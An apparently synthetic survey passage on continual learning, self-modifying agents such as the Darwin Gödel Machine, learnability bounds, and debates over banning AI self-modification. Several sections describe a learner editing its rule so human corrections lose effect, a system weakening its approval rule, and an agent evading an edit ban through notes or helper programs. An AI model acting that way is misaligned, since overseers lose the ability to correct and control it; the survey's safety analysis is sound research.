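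A few experiments skip training and have a model edit weights directly. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers a model with 27 billion weights whose best edit to itself raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 percent. It withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions, and nobody appears to have replicated the result. The article also mentions a larger jump, from 7.9 to 48.1 percent, after GPT-6 Astra edited a small model. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* explains that Astra was fixing a known bug, so the jump may mostly come from undoing the bug's damage.

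### Weights and context compared

Measuring how much frozen weights limit a model requires also testing it when it can keep its experience in its context. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of Qwen3.5-9B on 109 tasks from four settings: repairing one code library, managing files through apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and correcting queries to one database. Within each setting, the model received the tasks one at a time in random order. Only its first 16 attempts at each task counted towards its score. It could then learn from them, make 16 more attempts, and learn from those before moving on to the next task.

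The model could carry experience forward in two ways. The scaffold could put records of earlier successful attempts into the context, up to 75,776 tokens. The model could also update an adapter with GRPO, a kind of reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same task and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. The table gives success rates in percent, using the record-selection method that did best on average.

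| What carries over between tasks | Code library | Files | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weight updates | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Records in context | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Both | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

Unfreezing the weights raises the score by 8.2 points when the scaffold wipes the context after each task, but by only 2.2 points when it keeps the records. Lifting both restrictions raises the score by 22.8 points, 6 fewer than the sum of the two separate gains, so the two kinds of learning partly substitute for each other. The 2.2-point gain is also uncertain because the two means being compared have standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3. With a different method of selecting records, which also kept failed attempts, weight updates added 6.3 points and helped in all 20 task sequences.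 However, the score with both this method and the updates was still only 49.8 percent.

Updating the weights doesn't always help, even without records in the context. Mirtaheri and colleagues also tried SDPO, which trains the model to imitate the predictions it would make after seeing a successful attempt or the grader's feedback. With SDPO alone, the mean fell from 28.8 to 27.1 percent, despite an extra round of 16 attempts per task.

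The records saved the model from exploring each setting from scratch, but they also led it to skip checks. In the database setting, it increasingly submitted a correction without first running any queries. When the researchers added GRPO, the model went back to running queries, perhaps because GRPO rewards what works on the task at hand. The researchers didn't test whether the extra checks caused the extra successes.

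Both methods require extra computation. GRPO took eight training steps per task, while records in the context lengthen the input the model must process on every later attempt. The experiment covers only one fairly small model and sequences of 21 to 44 tasks. In the database setting, which had the longest sequence, weight updates did about as well as records, so they might compare more favorably over a longer period of use.

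### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training for long enough may lose the ability to learn, which Dohare and colleagues call loss of plasticity. Unlike catastrophic forgetting, loss of plasticity makes a network do badly on new tasks, however much it remembers of the old ones.

"Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning" describes a network trained on thousands of small tasks of equal difficulty, each requiring it to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. On early tasks the network got up to 88 percent of test pictures right. By the 2,000th task, it did no better than a linear network, a much simpler model. In another experiment, a simulated ant learned to walk, and its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although nothing in its surroundings had changed. Freezing the weights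 at 3 million steps would have preserved the ant's ability to walk, so for this system and learning rule, leaving them unfrozen made performance worse.

Dohare and colleagues trace the problem to three changes inside the network. Many units, the calculating elements that the weights connect, output zero for almost every input. Training can't easily reactivate them, because it adjusts a unit's incoming weights only on inputs for which the unit is active. The units that remain active become similar to each other. The weights also grow large, which makes them slow to change. A new network has none of these problems because it starts with small, random weights.

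Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps restoring a little of that initial randomness. It tracks how much each unit contributes, using a running average of

|output of the unit| × sum of |outgoing weights|.

The method periodically resets the unit that contributes least, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. In one experiment, it replaced about one of the 512 units in the last layer every 200 updates, and the network lost no plasticity. The collapse in plasticity therefore comes from the standard learning rule, and a better rule can prevent it.

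Large language models may also lose plasticity. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) trained models of 5 to 314 million weights on a series of languages and found the same decline in all of them. Larger models took longer to decline, but doubling the size less than doubled the delay. The decline also appeared when the mix of languages stayed the same. All these models are tiny by current standards. Dohare and colleagues also note that a small number of tasks may cause no loss. Loss of plasticity is thus a bigger concern for a model that trains for years than for one that makes a few hundred small updates.

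### Resets

Deleting what a network has learned sometimes improves it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that learn games and movement by trial and error. Such an agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and trains on it repeatedly, so it trains more often on its earliest experience than on anything later. It can fit that early experience so closely that it learns little from later experience.

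In one test, the researchers trained an agent 100,000 times on its first 100 steps, and it never recovered, even after almost a million more steps. In another, an agent failed because it trained too often on each piece of data. When the researchers gave its replay buffer to a fresh network, the new agent quickly learned the task. The failing agent had collected good enough data but could no longer learn from it.

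The researchers therefore reset part or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals but kept the replay buffer, which stores the system's past experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised the typical score of one learning method, SPR, from 0.380 to 0.478. On simulated movement tasks, the score rose from 501 to 656 for the method SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ. Scores fell sharply when the researchers also emptied the buffer. These resets are the opposite of ending a chat session, which deletes the record of experience but leaves the weights unchanged.

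The method doesn't carry over directly to language models. *FIRE* (2026) reset a language model completely before training it on new data, and the reset model did worse than one that had lost some plasticity but kept its knowledge. Moving the weights only part of the way back towards a fresh start did help. The Atari agents could use their buffers to relearn what they had lost, but a language model would have to repeat most of its original training. Akyürek and colleagues avoid this problem by discarding only the adapter after each puzzle. Their model can't lose plasticity or old knowledge from one puzzle to the next, but it also can't build on its experience.

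### The dispute over continual learning

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a lack of continual learning, more than a lack of raw intelligence, keeps current AI systems from doing most human jobs. In his analogy, recounted in TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2025), a child tries to play a piece on the saxophone, fails, writes notes on what went wrong, and leaves. The next child reads the notes and has one try. However good the notes get, none of the children will become a musician. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a major bottleneck.

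*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, by nathom, argues that frequent retraining by the developer does not meet this objection. A developer could train each month's release on records of the previous month's work. The shop's assistant would then get better at customer service in general, but it would learn the shop's product codes only if they were in the training data.

*When Memories Get Good*, another LessWrong essay, predicts that better notes will mostly solve the problem of learning after training, without any theoretical breakthrough. It attributes today's poor results to the quality of the notes. To write a useful note, a model has to distinguish what it learned from the current context from what it already knew, predict how a fresh copy of itself will respond to the note, and keep the note as short as possible. Models may get better at this as their general abilities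 improve.

The saxophone analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words. Much of what an office assistant learns on the job, such as codes, procedures and customers' preferences, can be written down. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026), which argues against relying on notes, accepts that a rule or program kept in the context can apply to new cases. Its objection to longer context windows is that models use only about 20,000 tokens effectively, even when the window holds 128,000. Mirtaheri and colleagues found large gains with up to 75,776 tokens of records, but their results don't show how much of that text the model used.

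Some people agree that continual learning matters but expect it soon. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying it may be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. The results published that year fall short of a clear success. Models can now update their weights usefully on a particular problem or a short series of tasks, but no experiment described here follows a model through months of ordinary work. *Position* (2026) argues for combining both kinds of learning, with a working memory for the current task and a separate long-term memory around a trained core model. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues gives this some support, since using both produced a small extra gain.

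Frozen weights limit a system little when a job's lessons fit into the context and the scaffold keeps good records. They limit it more if the task is unlike anything in the training data, as with the ARC puzzles, or if the lessons outgrow the context. The context can fill quickly. In the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, one attempt could take up to 24,576 tokens, so three long attempts could fill the space for records. Summaries would make more room, but *Continual-ARC* (2026) cites evidence that a memory which a model keeps rewriting helps at first and then gets worse. The paper's screening of about 200 benchmarks and methods found none that compares memory with weight updates on recurring tasks.

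## Limits on rewriting one's own code

An agent with frozen weights can still modify itself by editing its scaffold. The shop's assistant, for instance, could add a step that compares each refund with the order before paying it. Most self-modification experiments involve scaffold edits, because editing a few files costs far less than retraining a large model.

Self-modification can also go beyond the scaffold. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) distinguishes five things a system might rewrite: its learning rule, the set of functions it can represent, its architecture (how information flows between its parts), the computing machinery it runs on, and the rule that approves changes. One edit can alter several of these. If the assistant adds a second model to check its drafts, it changes its architecture and the answers it can produce. An edit to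 the approval rule has the widest effects, because it changes which later edits are approved.

### The Gödel machine

One very strict approval rule requires a mathematical proof. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves.

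The machine starts with two programs. One solves problems and can be any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the machine's remaining lifetime. The proof searcher produces candidate rewrites, each with an attempted proof that

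utility of rewriting now > utility of leaving the code as it is.

Once it has such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, the search continues, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the search would find later. If the search were going to find a much better one tomorrow, waiting would be worth more and the inequality would be false. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, because the machine does better by making it at once than by waiting for an alternative. The rewrite is optimal only relative to the axioms, the utility function and the initial proof searcher. A machine with false axioms about its environment could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

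Under this rule, the machine can change its goals only if the new goals score better by the old ones. It may also simplify itself. If repeating one action as fast as possible earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its code, including the proof searcher.

One reason useful proofs are hard to find is that, as Gödel showed, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to ignore some helpful changes because it can't prove they would help. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about such changes either. This reply is weak, since engineers routinely adopt changes without proof because they passed tests.

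The search can also take far too long. The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of its time. With 50 possible instructions, a program of ten instructions gets about one part in 50^10, or roughly 10^17, of that time. If that program could write the needed proof in a millisecond, the searcher might still take three million years to find the proof. Schmidhuber proves that the searcher is optimal up to a constant factor, but in this example the constant is about 10^17. The machine can reuse proof methods that worked before and can rewrite the searcher to speed it up, but it has to find its first useful proof without this help.

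Some improvements do have short proofs. To show that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth a moment's work, the machine only needs to prove that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility. Changes to an agent built on a language model are rarely so easy to prove useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a tool for running tests might help or confuse an agent, depending on the model's training and the task. Nobody has axioms that describe a network with billions of weights well enough to prove in advance which will happen.

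### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a test. Their Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that edit their own code. The archive starts with one agent, a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

Each round starts with sampling. A fixed program draws a parent from the archive, with a probability proportional to

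1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the share of test tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 if it has no children and 0.1 if it has four. A childless agent that solves 20 percent has a weight of about 0.05. Strong agents with few children therefore come up most often, but weak ones keep some chance.

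Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement in the form of a request to a software engineer. The parent then edits its own code to carry out the request, which produces a child.

The child agent then attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents that do well take longer tests of up to 200 tasks.

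Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The smaller gain on the full benchmark is unsurprising, because the search had picked the agent that did best on those 50 tasks.

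The language models' weights stayed frozen throughout. The agents improved only their tools and working methods, for example by replacing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, or by making several attempts and having a model choose the best. The models could already solve many of these tasks, but the starting scaffold prevented them from doing so, which makes these abilities blocked rather than absent under the earlier distinction. The researchers had deliberately kept that scaffold simple. Human engineers had already built an open-source agent for SWE-bench that did about as well as the final one.

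The 30-point rise on SWE-bench does not isolate the gain from removing a ban on self-modification. The run took about two weeks of computing, and o1 was given the benchmark's hidden tests when it suggested improvements, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. Some of the gain may also come from making more attempts per task, which a developer could allow without self-modification.

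### What the fixed parts contributed

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed. The table gives success rates in percent on the task subsets used in the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive, always edits the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
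| Archive, but always edits the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |

When the starting agent made every edit, the agents it edited improved by 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot. Letting the editors improve themselves added another 11 and 10 points. The fixed editor produced about 60 percent of the total gain on each benchmark, so a fixed editor, such as an AI system that designs other systems, is a fairly good substitute for self-modification. However, progress with the fixed editor slowed early, so the gap might widen in a longer run.

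In this experiment, removing the archive hurt performance far more than removing the agents' freedom to improve their own editing. The archive lets the search return to an older version or continue with a line of agents whose scores have dropped. Without it, one bad edit handicaps every later one, because the damaged agent has to make the next change. The final SWE-bench agent descends from two agents that scored lower than their parents. The archive and the sampling rule were hard-coded, so the agents could not edit them.

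These comparisons use small samples, and a 10-point gap on 50 Polyglot tasks is a difference of five tasks. But three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the final scaffolds to models that had not taken part in the search's tests.

| Benchmark and model | Starting scaffold | Final scaffold |
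|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the search) | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The paper's conclusion that the improvements carry over between models holds for SWE-bench, but the Polyglot scaffold raised the Claude models' scores by little more than one point. A ban on editing the scaffold can therefore greatly limit one model's performance and barely affect another's on the same tasks.

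### Successors and signs of levelling off

Later systems mostly change how the search picks parents or writes edits. The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by how well their descendants perform, since an agent that codes well may produce descendants that don't. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports the main theorem behind this machine, which is that under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate a Gödel machine. Real systems have to estimate the value from a limited number of tests.

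The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each edit on one failure, which may be an accident. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the editing agent more evidence by also comparing one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. By changing only the scaffold, the system raised the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on Polyglot from 50.8 to 93.3 percent. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 96.9 percent with the same scaffold, so Polyglot can show little further progress.

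Other systems lift restrictions that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents, a 2026 successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, as could Gödel Agent, which predates both.

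Scores from different papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own model, tasks and computing budget. In *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, Darzi, Balija and He (2026) gave several search methods the same number of test evaluations. They ran each method twelve times and scored the resulting agents on tasks not used in the search. Their own method predicts how good an edit will be before running it, using the parent agent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the edit. The table gives average success rates in percent. HumanEval+ is a set of short Python problems.

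| Agent | Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Polyglot, GPT-4o | HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 57.4 | 22.0 | 82.3 | 81.2 |
| Best of 96 early edits | 60.6 | 24.2 | 85.1 | 82.8 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 64.0 | 25.7 | 86.5 | 85.1 |
| Darzi and colleagues' method | 65.2 | 28.4 | 86.6 | 87.0 |

The gains over the starting scaffold are 4 to 8 points, much smaller than those of the Darwin and Mendel machines. One likely reason is that the starting scaffold already ran tests and retried after failures, so the search had less to fix. The two best methods are also hard to tell apart. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the 95 percent interval for the difference between them runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points.

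Progress slowed within each search too. On Polyglot with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first of 24 steps raised the average score by 2.7 points, and the other 23 together added 5.1. The first step benefited from what the method had already learned from the 96 early edits. None of this resembles runaway growth, in which each improvement makes the next one larger. But the searches were short and the models were frozen, so the results are weak evidence about a system that could also retrain its model.

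*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) treats an agent's code as data that a larger program manipulates. If the outside resources are fixed, including the language model and the test feedback, one unchanging program can simulate the whole process, including changes to the code that makes the edits. Rewriting can therefore make a system faster or more accurate, but it can't enable the system to solve a problem that no fixed program with the same resources could solve. By the same argument, a ban on editing code can be easy to get around. If an agent is barred from editing its scaffold but can write to the notes file that contains its working instructions, it can use the notes to make many of the changes it could have made with new code.

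### Capacity and the learnability theorem

All these systems choose edits by their scores on a limited number of tasks, and an edit can score well by luck. Wang and colleagues ask when a system that keeps changing itself can still rely on what it learns from limited data. Their answer depends on the system's capacity, a measure of how many different patterns a set of predictors can fit.

The usual measure of capacity for yes-or-no predictions is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the set of predictors can label in every possible way.

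In the paper's example, a predictor receives a number x between −1 and 1 and answers plus or minus, according to the sign of the polynomial w₀ + w₁x + … + w_d x^d. If the degree d is 0, the polynomial is a constant. It can give one point either label but can't give two points different labels, so the capacity is 1. If d is 1, the polynomial is a straight line. It can label two points in all four ways but can't label three points plus, minus, plus, because it crosses zero at most once, so the capacity is 2. In general, a polynomial of degree d can take any values at d + 1 points with the right choice of its d + 1 weights, but it can't give alternating labels to d + 2 points, because it crosses zero at most d times. The capacity is therefore d + 1.

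Capacity matters because it limits how far a measured error can be from the true one. With m examples and capacity K, the two differ by at most about

√((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

for every predictor in the set at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. (This leaves out a constant factor.) With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.6 percentage points for polynomials of degree 3 and about 10 points for degree 100. For degree 9,999 it is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A polynomial of that degree can fit 10,000 examples perfectly even if someone chose the labels by tossing a coin.

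Now suppose the system may raise the polynomial degree d by one whenever this increases its utility. Raising d never worsens the best fit to the examples, so each increase can look harmless or useful. Without a cap on d, the system can reach polynomials of every degree, and their combined capacity is infinite. Switching to a different training method doesn't increase capacity, because it changes how the system searches the set of polynomials without adding any to it.

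The combined set contains every predictor the system could reach under its own approval rule. The guarantee is that, for any desired accuracy and confidence, there is a number of examples that is enough for every data distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that this guarantee still holds after self-modification if and only if the combined set has finite capacity. If the capacity is finite, the bound above covers every predictor the system might end up with. With infinite capacity, any given number of examples is too small for some distribution.

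Both halves are classical results, but Wang and colleagues apply them to a new set. The choice of set matters in practice because capping the capacity of each version of the system doesn't necessarily cap the capacity of all the versions together. For example, the set of all polynomials has infinite capacity, even though a set containing any single polynomial has capacity 0. A developer who checks each version separately could therefore miss that the whole set has no cap.

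In the other direction, reducing a system's memory can also destroy learnability. Suppose a system has to learn a cutoff among the whole numbers, answering yes for the cutoff and every number above it. This task has a capacity of only 1, but if the system rewrites itself to use a fixed, finite number of memory states, it can no longer store every possible cutoff, and the learnability guarantee fails.

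### The Two-Gate rule

Wang and colleagues turn the theorem into an approval rule with two conditions. The system tests the old and new versions on validation data, examples that it didn't train on, and accepts an edit only if

- the new version's validation error is lower than the old one's by at least 2ε + τ, and
- all the new version's predictors belong to a set, fixed in advance, whose capacity is at most K.

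Here ε is the largest likely gap between a validation error and the true error, and τ is the required improvement. The rule uses 2ε because chance could make the new version's validation error too low by ε and the old version's too high by ε. The improvement left after subtracting both gaps must still be at least τ. The developer may raise the cap K when there is more training data.

This also limits the number of edits. If τ is 1 percentage point and the system starts 30 points above the lowest error it could reach, it can accept at most 30 edits.

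The rule requires a lot of data. With K = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 validation examples, the formula above gives an ε of about 3.6 points, so an edit must lower the measured error by 8.2 points to pass. With 200 examples, it must lower the error by 52 points. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench, treated as a single edit, would fall short of that threshold. With test sets this small, a developer who followed the rule would reject nearly every useful edit, along with the edits that scored well only by chance.

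The guarantee also depends on the system being unable to weaken the rule, which it has a reason to do if it would gain utility from edits the rule rejects. Wang and colleagues suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside the system, or requiring every edit to it to preserve the cap. The last option needs a checker for those edits, and the checker needs protection too. They don't claim to have solved this regress. An unchangeable or external rule is a hard-coded restriction, like the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive.

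A later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026), gives a safety reason for protecting the approval rule. In one example, a learner receives both task rewards and human corrections, and it edits its learning rule so that corrections count for less and less. Its work keeps improving, so tests of its current behaviour don't detect that people can no longer correct it. The paper proposes testing whether a batch of corrections still changes the system. The evidence so far is theoretical, apart from a small synthetic study.

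### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that every example comes independently from one fixed distribution, which poorly describes an agent at work. The shop's customers ask different questions in December than in June, and the assistant's answers affect what customers write next. Wang and colleagues accept that such cases need other mathematical tools, although they expect capacity to matter there too.

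The guarantee also covers the worst case, so when it fails, some data distribution would defeat the system, but the system may never encounter that distribution. Large neural networks often predict new data far better than worst-case bounds suggest, and Wang and colleagues explicitly don't claim that such networks fail. Learning theory also has a weaker guarantee, which allows the number of examples needed to depend on the pattern to be learned. The set of all polynomials meets this guarantee despite having infinite capacity.

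The theorem also does not show that a self-modifying system will keep growing. Wang and colleagues' proof that capacity can grow without limit applies to a system whose utility function rewards extra capacity for its own sake. A system whose utility function depends only on its error rate might stop at degree 3 if degree 4 fits no better.

On a real computer, the capacity of the combined set is always finite, so the system is safe under the theorem. For example, a scaffold that has to fit in a 100-kilobyte file can take at most about 2^800,000 forms. A set of N predictors has a capacity of at most log₂ N, so the capacity here is at most about 800,000. With a few hundred test tasks, a bound that large provides no guarantee, so the size of the capacity relative to the amount of data matters more than whether it is finite.

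The experiments fit this more modest reading. The Darwin Gödel Machine had no capacity cap, and its agents could write almost any Python program. Its gain on Polyglot was 24 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark, which suggests some overfitting, but most of the gain was real. The agents in Darzi and colleagues' experiment also improved on held-out tasks. None of these experiments ran the same system with and without a capacity cap, so they don't measure how much a cap would reduce ability or overfitting.

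## Banning self-modification when other systems can design the successor

A developer can forbid an AI system from editing itself and still let another system edit it. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, an editor that never changed produced about 60 percent of the total gain. How much improvement a ban on self-modification prevents therefore depends on what else is allowed, especially whether AI systems may do the research that produces their successors.

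### The known-algorithm agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described what a powerful AI might look like under such a ban. His page *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, on the explanatory website Arbital, covers agents that people build from algorithms they understand and that don't extensively modify themselves. Such an agent would get its power from something else, such as a very large cluster of computers. It might run something like deep learning on Google's or Amazon's machines, well enough to solve protein folding and build nanotechnology, while its builders continuously watched what it was working on. Ordinary training fits this design because it changes a network's weights without making the algorithm harder to understand.

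Banning self-modification would make several safety problems much simpler. One is reflective stability, which requires a system to keep its goals and safeguards when it changes itself. Another is ontology identification, or finding the parts of a system's internal picture of the world that correspond to things people care about. If a system changed how it represents the world, people might have to find those parts again. The ban would also make dangerous abilities easier to limit.

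A developer who bans self-modification gives up whatever ability self-improvement would have added. Yudkowsky says nobody knows whether a non-self-improving agent could be the first to reach a pivotal level of ability, one that lets its owners decisively change the world's situation. A cautious project could get there first with reasonable effort and coordination if self-modification adds little until late in development, but perhaps no reasonable effort would be enough if it adds a lot early on. This uncertainty is one reason MIRI did not focus only on non-self-improving designs.

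Developers who try to build an agent of this kind may not get one. Humans can't edit their own brains, but they invented calculators to do arithmetic differently from how their brains do it. An agent that can't edit its scaffold could likewise write and consult a separate program that reasons the way it would prefer to. Its supervisors would have to notice each case, and they might miss some.

### Christiano's objection

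Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objects in the page's comments that there is no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems designing AI. He argues that developers already use powerful software tools, that these tools will improve, and that human involvement will eventually stop helping. Suppose a lab bars its agent from editing its own code but has it write the code for next year's agent. The new agent can differ from the old one as much as a self-edited agent could. Christiano doesn't see how self-modification would change the nature of the problem if the lab can control the first agent.

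Christiano suggests the underlying worry may be that AI systems could become extremely good at designing more capable AI while being much worse at making it controllable. A lab would face this danger even if no system ever modified its own code, so it would have to refuse all AI help with AI design and accept slower progress. Christiano counts this as one more proposal to build inefficient AI and coordinate to hold off competitors who build efficient AI. He thinks such proposals are doomed unless the world becomes convinced that the situation is extraordinarily dire.

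He thinks an AI that designs successors against its owners' wishes doesn't restore the distinction, because the owners have already lost control by then. He allows an exception if AI improves extremely fast. A careful project's own AI might then create rivals inside the project, which could grow powerful enough to threaten the project before anyone reacted.

Yudkowsky replies that scenarios of this kind are the ones that worry him. He expects AI systems that create other AI algorithms to help "not at all" with control. As a precedent, he cites Eurisko, an early program by Douglas Lenat that improved itself somewhat but left all the problems of control to Lenat. He says the ban would be worthwhile only if a large organisation, perhaps with a lead in algorithms, could give up the benefits of AI improving AI without falling behind a medium-sized rival.

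This reply makes the rule much wider than a ban on self-modification, because the organisation now forgoes any AI-made improvement that people would struggle to understand, whichever system makes it. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore disagree more about how well AI systems will help with control than about self-modification.

Christiano grants that control research may be harder to automate. Experiments can show whether a new design performs better, but judging whether it is under control may require a human, who is slow and may not understand the system. He concludes that humans might have a comparative advantage in control research, though he sees no reason to think AI won't help at all. He also accepts that rapid redesign makes control materially harder, since an error in any round can carry over into later ones. But he thinks that if people can control one year's systems, those systems'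 help with design won't make control significantly harder the next year.

Recent evidence supports parts of both positions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, reports that AI systems working autonomously have found better solutions than human experts to one AI safety research problem. That counts against "not at all". It also reports that recent systems have become harder to oversee, and that nobody yet knows how to use AI systems reliably for oversight.

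### Development as a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) agrees with Christiano that AI systems can drive rapid improvement without editing themselves, but he finds this reassuring. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. As developers automate these tasks one by one, research as a whole speeds up, and each released system can still be a fixed piece of software.

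In Drexler's model, a development service collects data from many running copies of a system, uses it to build an upgraded version, then tests and releases that version. An agent that rewrote itself would learn only from its own experience unless it shared data, and it would skip the separate tests. It would also be harder to build, because its makers would have to fit all the skills of a research organisation into one agent. Drexler therefore sees little incentive to build self-transforming agents, since a service that develops new services already provides what they could offer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing recursive improvement as something that AI agents, humans, automated tests and computers can achieve together.

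Drexler's model describes well how AI development is organised today. Labs train a model, freeze its weights, test and release it, then use it to help build the next one. His account is less accurate about the tools, because he expected many specialised services. At leading companies, general-purpose language models now do much of this work, from writing code to proposing experiments.

Keeping AI systems unchanged after release doesn't settle the dispute over control, either. Drexler argues that basic research could be fast and open-ended without being a problem, because people would carefully manage the applications built from it. But if a research system put a flaw into a training method, every system trained with that method might share the flaw. Freezing the systems' weights at release would not prevent this, though tests before release might find the flaw.

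### How a gain could feed on itself

Claims that AI research by AI would bring a huge gain usually rest on a model from the economics of innovation. Let A be the level of AI software. A simple way to measure it is by the number of copies of a given AI that developers can run on the same computers, so A doubles when they can run twice as many. Let E be the amount of research labour. The model says that, up to a constant factor,

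increase in A per month = E^λ × A^(1 − β).

The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed research staff adds the same amount to A every month, so A grows by a smaller percentage each time.

While humans do the research, E is the size of the staff. Under full automation, the researchers are themselves copies of the software, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A and dividing by A gives

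growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ − β).

Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if it is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort: the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles software, which supplies more than enough labour for the next doubling.

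When β is 1, the growth rate is proportional to A^(r − 1). The table applies this to ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, assuming the first takes four and a half months.

| r | Growth rate after each doubling | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 15% faster | 4 times the initial rate | 2.2 years |
| 1.0 | unchanged | the initial rate | 3.8 years |
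| 0.7 | 19% slower | one eighth of the initial rate | 11.4 years |

The value of r determines the direction of the change, but its size also depends on β. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a median r of 1.2, but they assume that labour has weaker effects and that ideas get harder to find at a slower rate. With their median values, λ − β is 0.05, so each doubling speeds up growth by about 3.5 percent instead of 15.

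### Estimates of r

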